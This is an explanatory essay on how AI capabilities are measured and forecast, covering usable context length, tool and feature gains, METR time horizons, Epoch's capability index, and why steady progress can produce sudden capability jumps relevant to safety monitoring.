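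The simplest test of a long window is to hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long text and ask about it. Models soon did well at this, partly because the question usually repeats words from the needle. RULER, which Nvidia researchers published in 2024, added harder tasks, such as following a chain of references and counting frequent words. All 17 models they tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

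NoLiMa, a 2025 test from LMU Munich and Adobe, removed the words shared by the question and the relevant text. For example, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3 per cent on short texts and 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window.

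Epoch AI tried to measure the usable length of models' context windows with two benchmarks. One tests story comprehension, and the other, MRCR, tests whether a model can find the right passage in a long conversation that contains similar ones. For each model and benchmark, Epoch fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line gave 80 per cent accuracy. It then averaged the two lengths for each model.

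| Model | Version released | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 | 88% |

OpenAI's o3 had a context window one-fiftieth the size of Llama 4 Scout's, but by this measure it could use about 270 times as much text, so ranking models by advertised window size is almost useless here.

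The individual figures need care, though. A model that misreads a fifth of short passages will get a very short usable length, so the 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout probably reflect weak reading as much as trouble with length. Other estimates for the model are far higher. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* cites early Reddit users who reported that it began to degrade at 32,000 tokens, while aicentral's *The million token models* puts the point past 1 million. These estimates can all be right, because finding a name in a text is much easier than understanding what the text is about.

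The figures at the top of the table are also unreliable. The story benchmark stops at 192,000 tokens, so the 876,930 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is extrapolated far beyond the data. Versions of that model released in April, May and June 2025 scored about 14,000, 26,000 and 877,000. Some of this increase must be real improvement, but I doubt that anyone using the model would have described it as sixtyfold.

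If these numbers are roughly right, performance can jump suddenly, as features can. The longest usable context on Epoch AI's list rose from about 142,000 tokens to 877,000 in 16 days, which put it about four months ahead of its trend, though that trend is very short and steep.

Longer texts often contain harder questions, so it is difficult to tell whether a falling score reflects length or difficulty. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) held task difficulty constant and varied only input length. Across 18 models, they found that performance was uneven as the input grew. The design is good, though their employer, Chroma, had some interest in the result because it sells software that retrieves relevant passages so that models don't have to read everything.

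By late 2026 the best models had closed much of the gap on retrieval. In MRCR's hardest setting, a model must find the right passage among eight similar ones. Epoch AI reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in June 2025, stayed above 80 per cent in this setting only up to 8,000 tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a revised version of the test with inputs of between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with Gemini is rough because the test versions differ, but the usable length grew greatly over 15 months in which the leading advertised windows hardly changed.

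Reasoning over a long text is probably still harder than finding information in it. Subquadratic reports that SubQ Savant scores 92.6 per cent on RULER at 4 million tokens but 68 per cent on LongBench v2, which requires more reasoning.

The context window is also becoming less of a limit on how much material a system can work through. In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows, so it can work on a project far larger than a single window can hold.

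### Modalities and tools

A modality is usually a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a model accepts images, so it can only change in a single jump. Its growth rate before the jump is zero, and the formula for time ahead of trend divides by that rate, so the result is infinite however important the feature is. The date of the change can also be unclear. Anthropic announced tool use with Claude 2.1 in November 2023, but Willison noted that only a few partners could try it.

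Comparing models by their features can rank a model higher even if it is less useful for difficult work. Llama 4 Scout accepts text, images and video, and has a 10-million-token context window. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 19 months later, accepts only text and images, and its context window is about a tenth as long. The older model is ahead on both features, but almost nobody would choose it for such work.

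Two models with the same modality can differ just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both accept images. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where a perfect transcription scores 1, OpenAI reports 0.19 for Sol and 0.84 for Astra. The first model could look at a page of music and the second could largely read it, but a checklist has the same tick for both. (European Union guidelines do take account of modalities when they define general-purpose models.)

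A model with computer use takes screenshots as input and outputs mouse movements and keystrokes. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that developers no longer have to build a separate connection to every program, because the model can use the program as a person would. This greatly expands what a system can attempt, to tasks in almost any software with a visual interface.

At first, computer use had a much smaller effect on what a system could achieve. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, consists of 369 tasks in real desktop software, and people completed about 72 per cent of them. When Anthropic introduced the feature in October 2024, it reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from screenshots, scored 14.9 per cent, or 22 per cent with more steps allowed. By June 2026, about 20 months later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of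 the benchmark, and three rival or older models had scored between 76 and 84 per cent, according to a table published by CodingFleet.

Researchers have since moved to a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. On the part that works offline, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. These scores give partial credit for unfinished work, which can raise them considerably. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* lists 77.9 per cent for that model with partial credit and 41.7 per cent under strict scoring. The strict score is more relevant to someone who needs the whole task finished. Fable 5.1's scores are not directly comparable with Astra's, because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading.

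The software around the model affects the results too. The trade publication R&D World points out that Anthropic's OSWorld figures for Fable 5 reflect a repaired screen-zoom tool and a token limit raised from 16,000 to 128,000. It also describes a larger effect on Terminal-Bench, where models work through a text command line. Claude Opus 4.8 itself did not change, but its score rose from 74.6 to 82.7 per cent when Anthropic changed the program that connects it to the computer. That 8.1-point gain is larger than the 5.3-point gap that then separated Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5, a much more capable model.

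### What a tool is worth in training compute

Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to match the improvement from a tool or other addition.

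In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points to a model's benchmark score, and a search tool adds 7. Compute would have to rise by a factor of 10 to the power 0.7, or about 5, to match the tool, so the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same tool would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 25. The estimate therefore depends on how much compute raises the benchmark score, as well as on how good the tool is.

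Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompting methods, programs that let a model work in several steps, methods for choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates are for models that are now very old, so the exact factors may no longer hold.

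Newer results suggest that tools still matter. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, CodingFleet's table gives these scores for models available in June 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 7.7 |

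On this exam, Opus 4.8 with tools scored slightly higher than Fable 5 without them, so tools raised the score about as much as moving to a considerably stronger model. Converting that gain into compute would require both models' training compute, which Anthropic does not publish. CometAPI lists Fable 5.1 at 60.9 per cent without tools and 65.0 per cent with them, a gain of only 4.1 points. Stronger models may need to look up less, but one exam is weak evidence for that.

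Magic's 50-fold saving in compute can be expressed in the same unit, but it came from better pretraining rather than something added afterwards. This matters for monitoring because a customer or a stranger can connect a finished model to new tools, but only the developer can change how it was pretrained.

Compute-equivalent gain doesn't work as a unit for some tasks. GPT-6 Astra's training data end in April 2026, and no amount of extra compute would let it learn what happened in May. A search tool can find the answer, so the tool's compute-equivalent gain on that question is infinite. The same tool may provide no gain on a problem in pure logic.

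### What a feature list can tell an observer

A system's features are a fairly good guide to what it can attempt. A model that accepts only text cannot work from a screenshot, and one with no connection to other software cannot send an email. Long context windows may also make new kinds of work possible. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that they could help with a major weakness of current models, their limited ability to keep learning after release, if the cost of processing so much text falls.

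A missing feature is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone may add it later. A model released without a web browser may have one within a week, and a speech-to-text program lets a text-only model handle recordings. An observer would need a list of features for the whole system in use, and an open-weight model may be used in thousands of such systems.

The feature list also doesn't show how well a system will do what it attempts, so systems with similar features can differ in how dangerous they are. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same features. Both take images, operate computers and handle inputs approaching a million tokens. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 5.5 per cent and Astra 39 per cent on a test of exploiting software flaws from the previous three months. It judged that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

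## How steady progress produces sudden jumps

A measure can jump even when the underlying progress is steady. Planes, rockets and language models have all improved fairly steadily in one respect and then suddenly in another. This is mostly good news for anyone who wants a warning, because the steady improvement may be visible before the jump.

### The width of the Atlantic

For about eighty years, passenger liners broke the record for crossing the Atlantic by small margins. Then in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculated that the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

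The Atlantic crossing record jumped in 1919 because aircraft had gained enough range to cross, not because their speed had suddenly increased. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, an average speed that the record-holding liner reached in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. But the first planes flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time planes could fly that far, they had sixteen years of speed gains, which all entered the record at once.

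The size of the jump depends on the trend. The liners' record rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 in 1909, or 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate, ships would have reached 106 knots about 94 years after Alcock and Brown. That is much less than 351 years, but still a very large jump.

The same pattern appeared with missiles in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile travelled at about 10,000 knots, which was about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. The speed is uncertain, but a missile less than a century ahead of trend would have had a horizontal speed under 2,314 knots and come down within 300 kilometres, far short of intercontinental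 range.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its speed determines its range. Doubling the speed quadruples the range, if one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so the first missile able to cross was bound to beat the existing record by an enormous margin. She concludes, with hindsight, that the jump was plausibly predictable. The physics was centuries old, and someone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have worked out that delivery times would collapse once rockets were fast enough to span an ocean.

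A small context window or a missing tool can hold back a capable AI model, much as limited range held back planes.

### A fast trend beneath a slow one

Plane speeds also grew faster than ship speeds. They rose from about 26 knots in 1903 to at least 106 in 1919, or 9 per cent a year, against 1.4 per cent for liners. A narrow trend that grows this much faster than the broad one will eventually overtake it, and the overall record will then turn sharply upwards even if no threshold is involved. In Grace's example, rockets climb steadily higher each year while everything else improves more slowly from a higher starting point, so the altitude record for all man-made objects starts to rise faster when rockets overtake the rest.

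Suppose a record stands at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while a new technology stands at 10 and grows by 30 per cent. For nine years the new technology has no effect on the record. In the tenth it takes the lead with a result about 6 years ahead of the old trend. A year later, the record is 12 years ahead of where 2 per cent growth from that result would have put it. Overtaking alone therefore produces a trend break and modest jumps. The jump of 1919 was much larger because planes couldn't enter the record until they were already four times as fast as ships.

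This is a reason to track AI separately from the total. A security agency that tracked only the most serious cyberattacks, whether by humans or AI, might see little sign of AI while the best human attackers were still ahead, even if AI was improving quickly.

### When every step has to work

Some jumps come from how a task is scored. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *pⁿ*.

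| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On the 100-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent increases the average number of correct steps from 90 to 99, but it increases the chance of finishing the task almost 14,000-fold. The change would therefore look like a modest improvement to a grader who gave partial credit and like a new ability to one who checked only the final result.

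Real mistakes aren't independent, and a model may notice its own. Suppose a model that errs on 1 step in 100 learns to correct nine-tenths of its errors. Its effective reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though it is no more likely to get a step right the first time.

Average reliability can also mislead, so for a long task it is more useful to track the weakest step. If 99 of a task's 100 steps each work 99.9 per cent of the time and the last works 1 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 0.9 per cent of the time. If the last step improves to 90 per cent, the task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, although average reliability has risen by less than one percentage point.

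### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a long argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose in the same way at about 10²³ operations.

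Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise with more scale, as they did on Word in Context, a test of whether models understand what words mean in a given sentence. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. More scale was enough for Google's later model, PaLM, to score above chance. PaLM had broadly the same design as GPT-3 and was trained with about eight times as much compute as the largest version.

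Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. They assume that a language model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. If an answer has *L* tokens and must match exactly, accuracy is roughly that chance to the power *L*, as in the table above. If researchers count the wrong tokens instead, the score improves almost in proportion to the underlying chance, so progress looks gradual.

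They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions, since a test of 100 questions is too small to distinguish an accuracy of 0.1 per cent from zero, and found that even the small models did better than chance under the original exact-match score. They also deliberately produced a jump with small image models, which improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

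Schaeffer and colleagues' most quoted figure is that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. Both give either full credit or none for each question. This suggests that the choice of score may explain many of the jumps, but the evidence would be weaker if most of the tasks used those scores to begin with. The researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

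Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the loss was improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but they couldn't use the loss to predict at what scale the scores would jump.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the critics that exact match is often what people want. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and an answer of 37 is useless even though it is close. Wei thought a smooth metric would be very valuable if it predicted the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one did. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She said the Stanford work doesn't explain which scores will jump or when, so in that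 sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

For catastrophic risk, this reply seems right. Half of a cyberattack may do nothing, and a pathogen recipe with one critical error may produce nothing dangerous. Partial credit matters to the people an attack would harm only as a forecast of later success.

Attackers, though, can often try again. At 99 per cent reliability per step, a 100-step attack succeeds about once in three attempts. At 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in 170. That could be enough for someone running software against a private copy of the target, but impractical for someone who needs a month in a laboratory for each attempt. A person may also do the steps where the model usually fails. So a model can be dangerous well before it is reliable by itself.

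Researchers still dispute whether every jump disappears under a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) examined models at intermediate points in training on two broad knowledge tests. Performance rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores such as the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Sun and Wang, who analysed thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. These results may be compatible, because a plot of thousands of models could look gradual even if each family of models jumped at a different size, though Sun and Wang did try to allow for differences in architecture.

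### Gains that appear at a release

Outsiders see AI progress only when someone publishes a result, so they can mistake a gap in their data for a jump. AI Impacts worried about this when it studied Concorde, which set a transatlantic speed record in 1973. The researchers had found no records from the previous fifteen years. They concluded the jump was probably real, because a 1965 aircraft that set a subsonic record in 1979 was still much slower than Concorde.

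Language models also come in widely spaced sizes. The versions of PaLM had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), an increase of about eight times at each step. Wei accepts that a curve through many more sizes might be smooth, but says developers don't train models at such fine intervals. Some results, like GPT-4's loss on certain tests, were predictable from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, while others weren't predictable even from models with half the compute.

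Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company halves a model's error rate per step every quarter, from 4 per cent to 0.25 per cent over a year. On a 100-step task, its staff would measure success rates of 2, 13, 37, 61 and 78 per cent. If the company released models only at the start and end of the year, customers would see a jump from 2 to 78 per cent. Ajeya Cotra proposes that companies publish internal scores every quarter, which would let customers see most of the curve.

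Publishing internal scores wouldn't reveal everything. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn that if an outsider found a better way to use a model through its ordinary customer interface, users everywhere could suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Shah and colleagues plan on the assumption that general ability will improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. They have reasonable evidence that this holds for averages. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Another study found that scores on broad benchmarks were predictable only to within 20 points over a tenfold increase in compute, and that performance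 on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the total score was predictable.

An average can rise smoothly even if none of its parts do. If an AI goes from complete failure to complete success on each of 100 tasks overnight, but on a different night for each task, its average score climbs one point at a time. A forecaster could predict that average very well without knowing which task the AI would master next. If one of the tasks was breaking into a power company's network, mastering it would add only one point to the average.

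Attempts to predict performance on single tasks have a poor record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes a literature in which accuracy often follows a simple power law of training compute in controlled experiments, but frequently departs from it across the mixture of models and methods in real use.

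Shah and colleagues find the limited size of most sudden jumps somewhat reassuring. In a literature search, they found only a few tasks on which models went from chance to over 90 per cent in one step of scaling. In the two cases they describe, that step used roughly ten times more training compute. Most reported jumps were of 50 percentage points or less. They argue that a model must carry out complex plans reliably to cause the worst harms, and that a model that suddenly improves at one narrow skill will usually still be limited by its other skills.

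This argument is reasonable for the early stages, when many skills are missing. It weakens as fewer skills are missing, because the last one is also narrow, and gaining it can make the whole plan workable. A jump of 50 points is also enough for an attacker who can try again.

### Measuring the distance to a threshold

If a jump comes from a steady quantity crossing a threshold, a forecaster needs to know where the quantity is now, how fast it is moving and where the threshold lies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, illustrates this with a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's scale. The model passes the test when the score exceeds a fixed value. If the score is now *z*, the threshold is *τ*, and each tenfold increase in compute adds *a* points, then:

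*compute needed, as a multiple of today's = 10 to the power (τ − z) ÷ a*

If a model scores 52, the threshold is 60 and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 5 points, reaching the threshold would take 40 times today's compute. That would take about two years and eight months if training compute grew fourfold a year. If the threshold were really 58, it would take only two years, so overestimating the threshold by two points would mean eight months less warning. Faster research would shorten both estimates.

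People often have to guess where the threshold is for AI, whereas physics supplied it for missiles, and they may not even know which quantity to track. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing it rises suddenly. Anyone measuring the height of the jumps could easily forecast this, but the post argues that for many real tasks we may not know how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved the task. Shah and colleagues add that researchers may find a score that improves smoothly only after they have seen the sudden jump in performance and know from it where to look.

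The most promising way to predict these jumps so far is to make the task easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution and measured how accuracy changed with the size of the hint. A small model that scores near zero without help may score well when given half the solution, and a slightly better model will need a smaller hint. Accuracy rose smoothly with both hint size and model size, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use it to predict the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

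This cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted that a larger one would answer almost every competition mathematics question correctly. It got 12 per cent right, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. The researchers also tested a variant in which a stronger model steers the weaker one's choice of words. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted how a model trained with a thousand times more compute would score on school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while the ordinary method's was 13 points too low.

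This answers much of Wei's challenge, since the forecasts are of the all-or-nothing score itself. But the largest model in that second case had only about a third of the training compute of GPT-3, so the method's accuracy at the frontier is unknown. Training several copies of each small model, rather than one, also cut the average forecast error from 10.2 points to 3.3, but few companies would want to pay for the extra copies at large sizes.

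The method also needs a correct solution to draw hints from, so it can't be used for an attack that nobody knows how to carry out. It may work well for safety testing on known attacks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt at a long task and letting the model finish, though they haven't tried this on dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could start a model partway through a simulated network intrusion and record how much had to be done for it before it could finish. If successive models needed 80, 60 and then 40 per cent of the work done for them, the evaluator could extrapolate the trend even while every model still scored zero unaided.

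## Task performance: time horizons, combined indices and loss

A test can't show which model is best if every model fails it or every model passes it. Most AI benchmarks are therefore useful only for the short period when some models pass and others fail. OSWorld, for example, has already needed a harder version. Tracking progress for longer requires either combining results from many tests, as METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's combined index do, or using a measure that needs no tests, such as pretraining loss. All three measures show rapid progress, but in 2026 they began to give conflicting evidence about whether it had sped up.

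### Floors and ceilings

Equal improvements don't add equal numbers of points, even when scores are well away from zero and 100 per cent. Halving a model's failures raises its score from 60 to 80 per cent early on but only from 98 to 99 per cent later, so progress on a chart seems to stall just as the model becomes reliable.

Some benchmarks are designed in a way that makes early scores low. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, among others, tested their questions on the best models of the time and kept the ones those models got wrong. Part of the later rise in scores may only mean that new models have different weak spots from the models used for filtering. Kwa and colleagues also note that benchmarks saturate (scores bunch up near the maximum) faster and faster, which prevents a meaningful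 comparison between GPT-2, from 2019, and a model from 2025.

### The time horizon

METR's solution is to rank tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anything from one second to 30 hours. Some examples:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
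| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data between formats, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to a single very slow one. Each model then tried each task about eight times. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a partial score, they set a pass mark at about human level. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

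*chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* = *h*, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The formula gives it an 80 per cent chance of success on a 24-minute task, a fifth as long as the horizon, and a 20 per cent chance on a 10-hour task, five times as long. Real models have similar curves. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time.

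GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizons but hardly changes how fast they grow.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work by itself. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Among tasks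 of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a modest horizon may therefore be completely reliable at one particular long task, which matters if that task is dangerous.

### How firm the hours are

A model's time horizon depends on which people are timed on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues timed people repairing METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a capable newcomer than by an experienced employee.

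Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same amount raises or lowers the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks.

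The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although many of the tasks and models were the same. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the expanded collection.

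METR's tasks also limit how long a time horizon it can measure reliably. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered her forecasts much too conservative, but she also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. METR later added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

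A subtler problem is METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

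The leading models passed through this flat stretch between March 2023 and February 2025. In METR's revised figures, the time horizon rose over that period from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of that rapid growth probably reflects the tasks more than the models.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR replaced its overstretched tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or roughly tenfold growth a year. That doubling time falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for growth since 2023 and 89 days for growth since 2024, so it doesn't suggest that the pace changed sharply during the year.

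The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did noticeably worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

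These results measure the level of judgement and give little evidence about how fast it is improving. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", using 16 factors such as whether the surroundings changed while the model worked. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on messy and tidy ones. Judgement could also start low and improve at a similar pace, but finding out would take several rounds of the new tests.

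### Combined indices

A combined index estimates the difficulty of tests from the models' own results, with no human timing. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing people who have sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematical ability:

*chance that model i answers question j correctly = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))*

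Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values of all three that best match the results. The time horizon formula has almost the same form, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty, except that METR bases the difficulty on how long the task takes humans.

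The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a discrimination of 0.1, and their difficulties are 120 and 150:

| Model's ability | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 27% | 2% |
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Ability rises by 20 points from each row to the next. The score on the easier benchmark rises 46 percentage points in the first step and only 4 in the last, while the score on the harder one barely changes at first and then rises quickly. Someone who looked at only one benchmark would see fast progress in some steps and slow progress in others, even though ability rose steadily. The index can recover the steady improvement because enough models have been tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder one is than the other.

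The formula does not determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if 50 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the discriminations are halved. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that a single value means nothing by itself, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

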